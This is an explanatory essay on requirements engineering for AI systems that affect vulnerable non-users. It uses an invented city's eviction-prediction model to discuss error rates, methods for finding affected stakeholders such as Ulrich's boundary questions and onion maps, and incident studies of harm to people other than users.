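# Requirements engineering for AI systems that affect vulnerable people: finding those who never use the system, and weighing capability, ethics, privacy and human oversight

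## What it means to write requirements for people who will never use the system

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, deciding and writing down what a system must do, what it must not do, and how well it must perform. Each of these statements is a requirement. Many of the discipline's habits suit cases where the people who ask for a system also use it. But in welfare, housing, child protection and care, a caseworker usually reads the output, which affects a family that never uses the system.

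An invented city has 20,000 tenant households, of which 600 (3%) will lose their home within a year unless somebody helps. Its ten caseworkers can contact 1,000 households in total, so the city wants an AI model that reads its records and marks, or flags, 1,000 households for attention. Of those flags, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. This is ten times better than contacting 1,000 households at random, which would reach about 30 of the 600, but the model still misses 300, half of the households that will lose their home.

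### The work, and what AI changes in it

Requirements engineering consists of five activities, which overlap and repeat in practice. Elicitation means learning from people what they need, fear and will not accept. If someone cannot easily take part, the engineer may have to rely on a proxy, such as a carer, to speak for them. Analysis means sorting what people said and settling the contradictions. Caseworkers in the invented city might want to know as much as possible about each household, while tenants might not want the housing office to know about an illness. Somebody has to decide between them, and some of these decisions produce hard limits, which are requirements that no gain elsewhere can outweigh.

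Specification means writing the results down precisely enough that one person can build from them and another can test against them. A well-written requirement comes with a fit criterion, the measurement that shows whether the system meets it. Checking then covers whether the written requirements match what people need and whether the system matches the written requirements, which are easy to confuse. For systems that may do serious harm, this work includes an impact assessment, which sets out in writing, before the system is used, whom it may harm, how badly and what the organisation will do about it. The last activity is managing change after launch, when rents rise, the law changes, or caseworkers start using the list for something nobody planned.

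AI makes several parts of this harder. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule, for example that two months of unpaid rent triggers a letter, and anyone who can read the rule can object to it. The builders of a learned model supply past records and a training procedure, which produce a mass of numbers that nobody wrote, so a specification can no longer dictate behaviour case by case. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023), a review of earlier research, lists this among the recurring problems. Engineers struggle to define even a pedestrian for a self-driving car, and they often end up with requirements too vague to test.

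The model's errors also can't be removed one by one like ordinary bugs, because nobody knows in advance which 700 flags will be wrong. The requirement therefore has to specify error rates, and the choice of rate matters a lot. A contract that asks only for high accuracy could favor a useless program. In the invented city, the model is right about 19,000 of the 20,000 households (the 300 it correctly flags and the 18,700 it correctly leaves alone), which makes it 95% accurate. A program that flagged nobody would help no one, yet it would be right about 19,400 households, or 97%.

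Two other measures, precision and recall, are more informative. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 30%. Recall is the share of endangered households that the model finds, here 50%. Flagging more households usually raises recall and lowers precision, and it takes caseworker time that the city does not have. Ahmad and colleagues, following a guidebook from Google, put the choice between false alarms and misses under "user needs", but in the invented city both mistakes mainly harm people other than the user.

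The choices of what to predict and which records to learn from are also requirements, whether or not anyone writes them down. The city wants to find households that will lose their home without help, but no record shows which ones those are. If a household received help last year and kept its home, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The builders have to predict something the records do contain, perhaps a court's eviction order. A family that gave up its tenancy before the hearing and moved in with relatives then counts as not having lost its home, and training will push the model to pass over similar families. If most of the training records come from households already in touch with the housing office, the model will probably work best for people who ask for help. Because these choices look technical, a data scientist can make them without anyone in the housing office noticing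 that they determine who gets a call.

### Four kinds of requirement

It helps to separate four kinds of requirement for these systems, because different people tend to argue for each, and each needs different evidence to show that the system meets it.

- A capability requirement states what the system must be able to do, and how accurately. In the invented city: of every 1,000 households the model flags, at least 300 must be households that would lose their home within a year without help.
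- An ethical limit states something the system must not do, or that nobody may use it for, even if it would work. Nobody may use a flag as a reason to end or refuse a tenancy.
- A privacy requirement is a rule on which personal data the organisation may collect, infer, combine, show or keep. The city may use rent arrears to produce flags but may not combine them with medical records.
- An oversight requirement states what a named person must be able to see, question, change or stop, with the time and authority to do so. The caseworker handling a household must be able to remove a wrong flag the same day, without a manager's approval.

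Making a system more capable does not resolve concerns about ethics, privacy and human oversight. A list of the households most likely to lose their home is useful to a caseworker trying to help them, but it is just as useful to a landlord who wants them out before the arrears grow. A more accurate model makes the list more effective for both purposes.

### Why the user is the wrong place to stop

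A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a system or is affected by it. A user is a person who operates the system or reads its output as part of a task. An affected non-user, called an "indirect stakeholder" in the design literature, is a person who never operates the system but whose life it changes. Systematic methods would certainly produce a longer list, but a first one for the invented city might look like this.

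| Who | Contact with the system | What it can cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers (users) | Read the flags and contact households | Hours spent on households that needed nothing |
| Team manager (user) | Reads the list to share out the work | A misleading picture of where the need is |
| The 300 households rightly flagged | None; a caseworker calls | Questions about money and family, as the price of help |
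| The 700 households wrongly flagged | None; a caseworker calls | Worry, intrusion, a mark on the file that may last |
| The 300 households missed | None; nobody calls | Their home |
| Children, partners and lodgers not named on the tenancy | None; the records may not mention them | The same loss as the tenant, with less say |

Many of the people in the lower rows are vulnerable, in the sense that they are more likely than others to suffer harm from the system, or less able to avoid, contest or recover from it. (The word is itself in dispute.)

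For some purposes, it is enough to consult only the users, who here are the caseworkers. They are easy to reach, they know the work, and many of them care about tenants and will speak up for them. They also make the calls, so they will learn about many of the 700 wrong flags and can describe how those conversations go. But they can't report on the 300 missed households, which never appear on any list they see. A design process could interview every caseworker and give them everything they asked for without reducing the number of missed households.

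Caseworkers and tenants also want some different things. A wrong flag takes up part of a caseworker's afternoon, but it may harm the household much more. A caseworker who dislikes the tool can complain to a manager or quietly ignore it, while a tenant may not know that it exists.

### What the incident records show

How often AI harms people other than its users is partly an empirical question. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections in which people review each entry. For each incident, the researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups harmed, up to two harms, and every technical or human failure that contributed. Two of the researchers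 trained together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and met to settle every disagreement.

*Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a set of slides by Li and Bickersteth on the same work, illustrates the method with one case. A lawyer in Colorado filed a motion citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The failures were the fabrication and the lawyer's improper use of it, and the harms were to reputation and civil liberties. The coders recorded the lawyer as a harmed end user and the lawyer's client as a harmed individual beyond the end user.

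Li and colleagues' main finding is that most of the incidents harmed "non-interacting stakeholders", their term for those who did not directly or intentionally interact with the system. They write "most" in the published paper and "the overwhelming majority" in the preprint, but give no percentage. The pattern is strongest in the largest category, harms to autonomy, which has 178 instances, almost all of them impersonation or the loss of rights over one's own work or likeness. All but one of these instances harmed people or organisations other than the end user.

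Some of this comes from the coding rules. When a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. When there were more than two harms, they kept the two most severe. They judged severity partly by the size of the group harmed, which tilts the count towards society and away from the single user. The category is also broader than "affected non-user", because it includes society at large and organisations, such as magazines overwhelmed by machine-written submissions.

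In an earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incident reports by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. Li and colleagues report that, in contrast to their own findings, the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most of the harms were not malicious. They attribute the difference to technology, since the 639 reports covered all types of AI and generative AI lends itself to deliberate use against third parties. Malicious use was the most common failure in their own sample, with 198 instances. They also cite a small study of speech generators in which, as in their sample, most harms fell on someone other than the person operating the tool.

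This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in other ways that could explain the result. People coded one study and language models coded the other. The date of each sample also matters, because the mix of reported incidents is changing. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes a steady rise in incidents that arise from use of the technology, such as deepfake scams. The results also depend heavily on what counts as interacting with a system. If a tenant fills in an online form and a model scores the answers, one coder could reasonably call that direct interaction, while another could reasonably say that the tenant dealt with the housing office and never with the model.

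*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) handles this better by distinguishing two other groups from direct users. It sorts all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database into overlapping groups. "Participants" meet an AI system because they are doing something else, such as applying for a job. The "public" are people harmed in the course of civic life they cannot opt out of, such as applying to a government office. The public suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35%, and vulnerable individuals in 34%. The coders therefore recorded no harmed user in 65% of incidents, although employees had a separate category and some of them may have been users in the sense meant here. "Vulnerable" means harmed because of a protected characteristic, with poverty and old age among the examples.

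The choice of database also affects how many incidents a researcher finds. Li and colleagues left out a third collection, the OECD's incident monitor, because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harm to children, used all three collections and found 1,331 incidents. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, so a researcher who left it out, as Li and colleagues did, would have had 188.

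None of these collections is well suited to showing what happens to a family in the invented city. They depend on news reports, which favour surprising and easily understood events. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they would not count a household that never receives a phone call. Only one of the harms in the 499 incidents was a loss of benefits or entitlements. That count probably understates how often automated systems deny people benefits, since generative AI was not the usual tool for such decisions and wrongly refused claims seldom make the news.

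The organisations that run the systems do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 of 9,001 incidents to the risk disclosures that companies file with the US securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. For half of the matched incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. That share rose from 41% for harm to individuals or organisations to 78% for harm to society. The result is not very surprising, since these filings exist to inform investors. Some organisations that run such systems, such as a city housing office, do not file these disclosures at all.

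The incident studies support the fairly modest claim that harm to people other than the user is common enough that nobody should assume it won't happen. They cannot show how often it happens in housing or welfare. The invented city provides a better argument for considering people other than the user, because the people who operate the system there cannot see those who bear its worst errors.

### What practitioners write down

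There is little evidence on what requirements engineers do about this. In a survey, Ahmad and colleagues asked people who build AI systems which types of requirement they specify. Of 29 respondents, 21 specified what the AI component should do and 15 specified requirements for data. Six specified ethical requirements, the lowest figure for any type listed, and three specified no requirements. Only 12 picked the feasibility of using AI as something to settle at the requirements stage, and 10 mentioned trying to reduce bias when selecting data.

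These numbers give only a rough picture of practice in or before 2023. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and fewer than half of the 65 people who consented finished the survey. Sixteen respondents described themselves as researchers, most of whom also had another role, and only three had worked in requirements roles. The survey also doesn't establish why ethical requirements were so rare. Ahmad and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including time and budget pressure, a belief that ethics belongs with high-level objectives, and unfamiliarity.

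Ahmad and colleagues built the survey's framework from guidelines published by Google, Microsoft and Apple and from earlier research. It covers six areas: user needs, model needs, data needs, feedback and user control, explainability and trust, and errors. People who are affected by a system but don't use it come in mainly through the advice that data should cover all groups. None of the six areas covers what these people need or would refuse, and this gap seems more informative than the survey's percentages.

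More recent work on developers' priorities has the same focus. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits, such as speed or explainability, an AI system should have for particular tasks. They then had a language model judge, from news reports, whether an incident would still have happened if the system had had the trait workers preferred. By that test, mismatches with workers' preferences caused 83% of the workplace incidents they could link to a task. They attributed 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, who tended to favour speed and efficiency.

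That is a good reason to take users seriously, since a caseworker with a rushed, unexplained tool will pass its mistakes on to tenants. But the benchmark throughout is what workers want. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues themselves mention welfare tools that misclassify vulnerable people and deny or delay their benefits. Such a tool could have every trait its caseworkers asked for and still wrongly reject a family.

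## Finding the people a system affects

A first list of stakeholders usually comes out of a meeting and tends to contain people the attendees already deal with. Even a careful list, like the earlier one for the invented city, leaves people out. Several methods can help find them. The methods start from different places, such as the data or the system's purpose, so each tends to miss people another would find, and it is worth using at least two.

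### Following the data and the decision

The method that takes the least work has no standard name. It needs only an inventory of the data and a description of what happens to the output, which the builders should have anyway. The engineer works backwards from each data item, asking whom it describes, who recorded it, and who has no such record. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), in *Data Justice in Practice*, a guide for developers from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, similarly say that good data should make clear who observed and recorded it, when, and "who it is about". The engineer also works forwards from each output, asking what somebody does with it, whom the result affects, who goes without because of it, and where the output ends up.

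For the invented city, a first pass might look like this.

| Data item or output | People it leads to |
|---|---|
| Rent payments | The tenant; a relative who pays the rent from another account |
| Tenancy file | Joint tenants; children; an emergency contact; a former partner who moved out but is still on the file |
| Complaints and visit notes | The neighbour who complained; the officer who wrote the note |
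| Past eviction orders, used for training | Former tenants, who are no longer among the 20,000 households |
| The list of 1,000 flags | Households just below the cut-off; people who come to the office for help unprompted |
| The phone call | Whoever answers, perhaps a partner who knew nothing of the arrears |
| The flag left on the file | The same household in later years; any official who reads the file |

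The former partner shows why it helps to examine individual fields. If she left a violent man, her new phone number may still be on the file, and a careless call or letter about the arrears could tell him where she is. If the notes accuse a former partner of something, he may never have seen the accusation, and it could be wrong. Neither former partner is still a tenant, so neither would appear on a list that began with "tenants".

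The forward half leads to people who lose out to others. Suppose the model gives every household a score and flags the 1,000 highest. The household in place 1,001 gets no call, even if its score is almost the same as that of the household in place 1,000. All 300 missed households are below the line, mixed in with the 18,700 that will keep their homes. If the ten caseworkers spend their days on flagged households, a family that walks into the housing office to ask for help may wait longer than before. The model has no data on that wait, and a test of the model's accuracy would not detect it.

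The chain can get long when a system contains bought-in parts. If the city used a language model to summarise visit notes, working backwards would lead to the people who labelled its training data and the people whose web pages went into it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, count both groups as stakeholders and point out that many people in the web data don't know they are there.

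This method cannot find people whom neither the data nor the decision reaches. For example, a tenant may stop reporting a broken boiler because she has heard that the housing office scores people. Her boiler stays broken because of the model, but no data item or flag leads to her.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing at the University of Washington around 1990, sorts people by their contact with a technology. Direct stakeholders interact with it, while indirect stakeholders are non-users whom it affects. The team lists the roles in each category and what people in each role might gain or lose. One person can have several roles; for example, a caseworker in the invented city may also rent from the city and have a score of her own.

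To identify indirect stakeholders, a team has to consider people who don't use the system. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctor is the direct stakeholder, while the patient, family, carers, insurers and hospital administrators are indirect ones.

Friedman and others have since added about seventeen methods, a few of which help to find the people a system affects. One is a set of cards that prompts the team to think about stakeholders, time, values and how widespread the technology might become. Another is the value scenario, a short story the team writes about the technology after many people have used it for a long time. For the invented city, the story could be set ten years ahead, when every landlord in the region runs a similar model and they share results. It would then include people who were flagged years earlier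 and are applying for a new tenancy. The team could not have found them by following the data, because that data flow does not exist yet.

The "indirect" category is very broad. It includes both a child in a flagged household and a taxpayer who has never dealt with the housing office, and the distinction gives no guidance on where to stop adding people. It can also be unclear whether someone is direct or indirect, as with a tenant who fills in an online form that a model scores.

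### Onion maps

Ian Alexander, a requirements consultant, arranges stakeholders in rings around the product, like the layers of an onion. The first ring contains the people who operate and maintain the product, and the second contains those who benefit from its work. The third is the wider environment, which includes regulators, politicians, financial backers and people whom the product might harm. Each ring has standard roles, and the team tries to name somebody for each role. If a role is empty, the team has reason to look further. In the invented city, the maintenance role might well be empty, and the team would discover that nobody is responsible for correcting an address or retraining the model.

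The maps also include hostile stakeholders, who want the system to fail or want to misuse it. For a list of households in trouble, these could include a debt collector, a violent former partner and an employee curious about a neighbour. None of them should have a say in what the system does, but each is a reason to set requirements for who can see the list. The team should use the label carefully, because a tenants' union that campaigns against the model is also hostile to the project but may know more about its likely harms than anyone on the team.

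Surrogates stand in for other people, and they overlap with what requirements engineers call proxies. A regulator may stand in for the public, or a team manager for tenants. Marking them as surrogates on the map helps engineers remember to ask when each one last spoke to the people they represent.

The rings show how far people are from the product, which is a poor guide to how much it could harm them. The 300 missed households belong near the outside because they have no contact with the system, yet they lose their homes. A team that starts at the centre and works outwards will drop these households first if it runs out of time.

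### Ulrich's twelve questions

Critical systems heuristics, which the Swiss social scientist Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s, starts with the system's purpose. Its central idea is the boundary judgement, a decision about which people, facts and aims to take into account. People often make these judgements without noticing. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) argue in *Critical Systems Heuristics* that every plan is partial, in that it covers only some of what might be relevant and serves some people better than others.

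Ulrich's *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* sets out twelve questions for bringing the judgements into the open. They fall into four groups, which cover where the system's purpose comes from (motivation), who controls what it needs to succeed (control), whose knowledge it relies on (knowledge), and what entitles it to affect people who had no part in it (legitimacy). Each question has two versions, one about how things are and one about how they ought to be. Here are the questions in plain words, with possible answers for the invented city.

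| Question | Is | Ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation** | | |
| Who benefits? | The housing office and the households it reaches | All 600 households that would lose their home |
| What is the purpose? | Better use of caseworkers' time | Fewer lost homes |
| What counts as success? | The share of flags that are right | Homes kept, including among households nobody flagged |
| **Control** | | |
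| Who can change the measure of success? | The head of housing | The head of housing together with tenants |
| What do they control? | Ten caseworkers and the model | Also the terms for repaying arrears |
| What is outside their control? | Rents, benefits, the courts | Whether a household accepts help |
| **Knowledge** | | |
| Who counts as an expert? | Data scientists and caseworkers | Also people who have lost a tenancy |
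| What knowledge counts? | Past records | Also why families leave before a court hearing |
| What is supposed to guarantee success? | Accuracy on past records | Checks on households the model passed over |
| **Legitimacy** | | |
| Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | Nobody | An advice charity |
| How can they escape the system's assumptions? | They can complain about a caseworker | They can refuse scoring and still get help |
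| Whose view of the problem prevails? | Homelessness starts with unpaid rent | Room for the view that it starts with high rent |

The right-hand column intentionally contains one person's opinions, and a finance director or a tenant would fill it in differently. Ulrich expects the two columns to differ and treats each difference as an open question about the boundary.

Asking these questions identifies several groups of people who were not found through the data. Asking who should count as an expert adds people who have already lost a home, as a source of knowledge rather than as training data. Asking about control adds staff at the benefits office and the court, who can undo a caseworker's work. Asking about escaping the system's assumptions adds tenants who would like to be left alone. Answering "high rent" to the last question adds households with perfect payment records that are about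 to leave because they can't afford the next increase. A model trained to predict eviction orders would probably miss these households.

Ulrich uses the term "witness" for someone who speaks for those who are affected but not involved and cannot argue their own case. Ulrich includes future generations and the natural world among them. In the invented city, an advice charity that meets families after they have left would be a good witness for those who gave up their tenancy before the hearing. The entry in the left-hand column is "nobody", which is probably the usual answer in practice.

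Ulrich warns against treating the questions as a way to find the right boundary, because he thinks no method could do that. The questions help people see what they are assuming, and the choice of boundary is then a matter for legitimate, democratic decision. A reader who had used the questions in interviews for a master's project told Ulrich that people liked the idea but found the questions wordy and hard to use. He replied that a short version is enough for most people once they understand the intent.

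### What happened on Homesound

Duboc, McCord and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice*, tried the questions on Homesound, a project in Spain to support frail older people living at home. Sound sensors would detect unusual noises that might mean an accident or a change in routine, which can be an early sign of dementia. A requirements engineer who knew the project but not the method answered the twelve questions. Two researchers who knew the method helped criticise the answers, and the engineer revised them, which led to six versions in all.

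The first version named older people as the beneficiaries and greater independence as the purpose. It defined success as more years living alone at home, with fewer distressed calls to carers as one sign of it. On reflection, the researchers concluded that this version relied on the engineer's memory and most likely reflected the developers' point of view. For the second version, they went back to notes from earlier interviews and added families as beneficiaries and relatives' peace of mind as a purpose. This addition is significant because what reassures a daughter may not be what her father wants.

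Interviews with a social worker and a psychologist changed more, leading the researchers to conclude that the system would provide security rather than independence, since it could not meet anyone's physical or emotional needs. They also concluded that the number of calls was a false measure of success. A person may call less often because she is well or because she has given up calling. A philosopher then raised the possibility that families would come to rely on the sensors and human contact would be lost. In the same interview, the researchers discussed whether the technology could reduce older people's autonomy, including their right to decide when they get help. Autonomy became a main aim in the fourth version. For the fifth, a security specialist doubted whether microphones in the home were the best solution.

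The researchers produced the sixth version by transferring the results to Volere, a widely used template for requirements documents. Having to write definite requirements led them to drop some of the more ambitious aims, such as reducing the burden on social security, because they judged that the system could not achieve them.

The main value judgement that emerged was how to balance safety and self-determination. Duboc and colleagues found that a badly designed system could reduce the autonomy it was supposed to increase, and they report that the developers had not questioned this before. This is a substantial result for a few interviews and some structured argument, but it comes from one project, and the people who applied the method also judged it. Most of the changes directly followed a conversation with a new expert, so it is hard to say how much came from the twelve questions and how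 much from talking to a social worker. The questions do seem to have influenced the choice of interviewees. For example, doubts about the measures of success led the researchers to interview people who work with the elderly.

The largest gap is that none of the six versions included older people's own views. Duboc and colleagues mention in a footnote that this work was still under way. Until then, families, carers and professionals had spoken for them, even though the project's method exists to protect people who are affected but not involved. The published summary of the six versions also doesn't list visitors or home-care workers among the people whose voices the sensors would pick up. An analyst following the data would have found them almost at once, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

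There is little evidence from elsewhere, especially in requirements engineering. Ulrich and Reynolds describe using the questions in rural planning in Botswana and Guyana. *Towards Ethics-Driven Requirements Engineering* (2025), which proposes combining the questions with an ethical framework for self-driving vehicles, mentions limited documented experience and a lack of empirical studies.

### Prompts for developers

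The Turing guide is more conventional and gives project teams tables of prompts to fill in. The team describes the system, its setting and its data, lists the people who may affect it or be affected by it, and considers how the system could bear on twelve principles, from human dignity to the rule of law. Leslie and colleagues want teams to do this before choosing how to involve people, and to repeat it each time they use the guide.

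Some of the less obvious prompts are the most useful for finding people. One is about how many people the project would reach, for how long and over what area, if it grew as much as its makers hope. Another is about whether the team collected its data for this purpose or is reusing it. In the invented city, that would point the team to tenants who reported a damp bedroom to the office to get it repaired and never expected the information to help predict an eviction. A third prompt, about uses outside the intended scope, partly overlaps with the hostile stakeholders on an onion map.

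In the guide's next step, team members compare their own age, education, income history, disability and position in the organisation with those of the people affected, and consider which missing viewpoints would improve their assessment. If nobody on the city's team has ever been behind with the rent, they may all imagine a call from the housing office as a friendly offer and overlook that a tenant in arrears might not answer it.

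The central prompt, however, is to identify the stakeholders, which doesn't help a team that doesn't already know who they are. The first prompt about benefits mentions only "users and customers", and the needs of other affected groups come up only after the team has listed those groups. Leslie and colleagues published the guide as a consultation draft for all kinds of data projects worldwide, so a housing team will find many of its questions rather general. The guide is more useful for checking an existing list of stakeholders than for making one.

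### Lists drafted by language models

A language model can list stakeholders in seconds, and researchers have built several tools that use this ability. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe one that takes a planned use of AI and generates descriptions of the harms that common kinds of AI misbehaviour could cause different stakeholders. Other tools start from consequences that have already occurred. *RiskLens* (2026) gives the example of BLIP, which extracts undesirable consequences of technologies from online articles and sorts them.

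In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) showed GPT-4 a worked example about bank loans, then asked who the stakeholders would be for a system that screens job candidates at a company that "replaced their HR manager with this system". GPT-4 listed thirteen groups. Six shape the system, such as executives and developers, and seven are affected by it, including applicants' families, existing staff and trade unions. The paper prints both the prompt and the answer, so readers can judge the list for themselves.

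The list is decent, and longer than many teams would write. But the worked example already included the family and friends of loan applicants, so we can't tell whether the model would have listed families without that hint. The list also left out the HR manager who had just lost a job, though the prompt mentioned them. It omitted the past employees whose records would train such a system and the referees named in applications. Tracing the system's data would have identified both groups.

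Tantalaki and colleagues then kept only four of the thirteen groups: applicants, marginalised applicant groups, developers and the company. This was a reasonable way to keep their survey manageable, but it removed the families, the staff and the unions. They asked 251 students at two European universities, most of them in technical subjects, to read short scenarios about biased systems and choose up to two harms for a given role. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. They present the results as lay perceptions rather than first-hand accounts. The study tests which harms people associate with which kinds of bias, but gives no evidence on whether the thirteen groups, or the four, were the right ones.

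*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who are trying out prompts for a new AI application. The tool builds an editable tree that branches from the application to its possible uses, then to the stakeholders in each use, and then to the harms each stakeholder might face. In an early design study, ten Google employees rated ideas for the tool. They found AI-generated uses and stakeholders fairly helpful, with average scores of 4.1 and 3.8, and liked being able to correct them. None of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms when writing prompts, while three of the four experts did.

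The later evaluation involved 42 people, and raters scored 895 harms for likelihood and severity. Scores like these measure the quality of the harms on a list but can't show who is missing from it. The tree lists uses first and then the stakeholders for each use, so it also leaves out anyone who would be affected only by an unlisted use.

Farsight's warning symbol can miss harms that go unreported, because it becomes more alarming when a prompt resembles news reports in the AI Incident Database. A family that loses its home because nobody called is unlikely to make the news, so a housing tool that causes this harm could get a reassuring symbol.

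More recent work has not settled the matter. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) found that AI assistance sometimes led to better impacts and mitigations, and that teams wanted help with their thinking rather than a replacement for their judgement. One prompt in the tool is for a risk written as a verb and an object in under ten words, such as "Amplifies discrimination in hiring decisions". This format omits the person harmed, although some answers will imply one. In *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), the researchers had a language model generate the stakeholders and then judge the risks from each one's position. They acknowledge that invented stakeholders may not capture the complexity and unpredictability of real situations.

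Who takes part in the tests also matters. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of developers with little interest in responsible AI, raises the possibility that earlier evaluations mainly attracted people who were already motivated. A tool that helps such people may do nothing for someone like the engineer in the Farsight design study who admitted to using compliance tools only when forced to.

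Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably write a fuller list, perhaps including the HR manager. But people cut the list from thirteen groups to four, for practical reasons that any busy project will share, so a stronger model may not prevent such cuts. A team can sensibly use a language model by writing its own list first, then giving the model the data inventory and asking whom each item describes. The team should check every addition and write down a reason for every deletion. A better test of these tools would take a real system with well-documented harms, withhold the record of those harms, and count how many of the affected groups the model and the team each found.

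### When to stop

One objection is that the list of affected people never ends. An eviction affects schools, employers, local shops and the relatives who take the family in. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises this difficulty for public-facing systems with the question "is everyone a stakeholder?" Ziems and colleagues concede that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem intractable and that there is no formula for choosing among them. An engineer with three weeks to write the whole requirements document may reasonably conclude that the list isn't worth starting.

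Part of the answer is that the list contains roles, and there are far fewer roles than people. The invented city's 20,000 households come down to perhaps twenty or thirty roles. The rest of the answer is a rule that makes the work finite. A role goes on the list only if the team can state two things:

- the path by which the system reaches that role, through data, a decision or somebody's reaction to the system
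- at least one requirement that might change because of it

The team stops when two consecutive passes, using different methods, add no such role. At least one person in the second pass should be new to the exercise. The team lists the roles that fail the test on a separate page, with the reason for each, so that others can challenge the decision later.

Relatives who take in an evicted family pass this test. The system's effect on them is easy to trace, and they are a reason to predict something other than eviction orders, which miss families that move in with relatives before the hearing. The corner shop fails because, although it may lose a customer, it is hard to think of any requirement for the model that would change as a result. Taxpayers pass because they are a reason to limit the cost, and one line is enough to cover them.

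This rule does not find the correct boundary, and if Ulrich is right, no rule could. Every project draws a boundary, and projects that never discuss it usually include only the users. Writing down the boundary and the reasons for it at least gives outsiders something to challenge.

The objection still has some force, because the team itself decides whether a requirement "might change", and a team with a deadline is likely to decide that few will. The witness, or somebody else outside the project, should therefore be able to put a role back on the list. The effort should also depend on the stakes. Leslie and colleagues accept that a system with little direct effect on people's lives may need less engagement with stakeholders, but that exception does not cover a system that helps to decide who gets a call before an eviction.

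Some people will still be missing from the list at launch because nobody could have foreseen them. The city should therefore reopen the list whenever it adds a data source, gives the output to a new recipient or uses the output for a new purpose, and whenever someone whose role isn't listed complains. Until then, the city can use the list as a starting point for deciding whose claims come first and whom to talk to.

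## Judging who is vulnerable and whose claims come first

The project team in the invented city now has a list of perhaps twenty or thirty roles, from tenants to the relatives who take in an evicted family. The team cannot give all of these people the same attention, and some of what they want will conflict, so it has to judge who is vulnerable and whose claims to deal with first. The most vulnerable people may not come first, because someone can be vulnerable in many ways and still have little at stake in this system.

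### Groups or circumstances

The older way to identify vulnerable people is to list groups, such as children, disabled people, older people and migrants. Ethics guidelines for research on people require researchers to identify and protect vulnerable participants, and researchers usually do this from a list. But *Vulnerability* (2021), a history of the idea in those guidelines, reports little agreement on which characteristics make a person vulnerable.

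The alternative is to look at circumstances, which the bioethicist Florencia Luna describes as layers that a person can acquire or lose one at a time. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* repeats Luna's example that a woman is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but is vulnerable if she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights. If she is also poor and cannot read, she is more vulnerable than a wealthy, educated woman under the same law.

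*Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* (Palk, Bitta and colleagues, 2020) presents Luna's approach as a method for committees that review medical research. The committee identifies as many layers of vulnerability as it can, using existing lists and definitions as prompts. It then looks for what would trigger each layer, turning a possible harm into an actual one. For example, a psychiatric disorder exposes someone to harm from stigma only where people stigmatise it. The committee then ranks the layers by how much harm they could do and how likely that harm is. Layers that create or worsen other layers rank highest. In the paper's example, a student with an undiagnosed disorder can't concentrate, fails her courses and leaves university, which makes her symptoms worse and may then damage her relationships.

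In the invented city, a similar cascade might begin when a tenant loses his job. He falls behind with the rent, becomes afraid of official letters and stops opening them, so he misses the one with the date of his court hearing. The city has data on his arrears but not on the unopened letters, which may matter more. If he is a healthy forty-year-old who was born in the city, he probably doesn't belong to any group listed as vulnerable.

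Some evidence suggests that layers describe people's lives better than groups do. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, a study in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam, first asked local informants whom to recruit as vulnerable participants. They named groups, including people with other illnesses, healthcare workers and wage workers. After analysing people's own accounts, the study concluded that several vulnerabilities could build up in one person and that layers were probably the better description. This is a judgement based on interviews, and it doesn't show that anyone would be safer if officials thought in layers.

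### The case against lists

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case against relying on lists. They make an ethical argument, without experimental evidence, about chatbots that address users warmly and remember what they say. Most of it also applies to a housing office.

A list of vulnerable groups has no natural end, because there is a good reason for each addition. A list that starts with minors, older adults and people with psychiatric diagnoses can grow to include bereaved people, carers, refugees and people who struggle with health information.

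The groups also overlap, and a better list would not solve the problems this causes. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for older, ill and isolated people conflict, a system might apply the strictest one, so the person with the most problems gets the most restrictions. Or it might arbitrarily apply whichever rule it matches first.

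Vulnerability also changes over time. Someone who is secure in January may not be in March, after a divorce or a diagnosis, but a system that classifies people only when they register will keep treating them as secure. This is a serious problem for the invented city, where the records might be months old when the model uses them.

Classifying someone as fragile also carries a stigma, which affects how others treat them and how they see themselves. If the city marked a tenancy file "vulnerable", an official could read the label years later, when the reason for it no longer applied.

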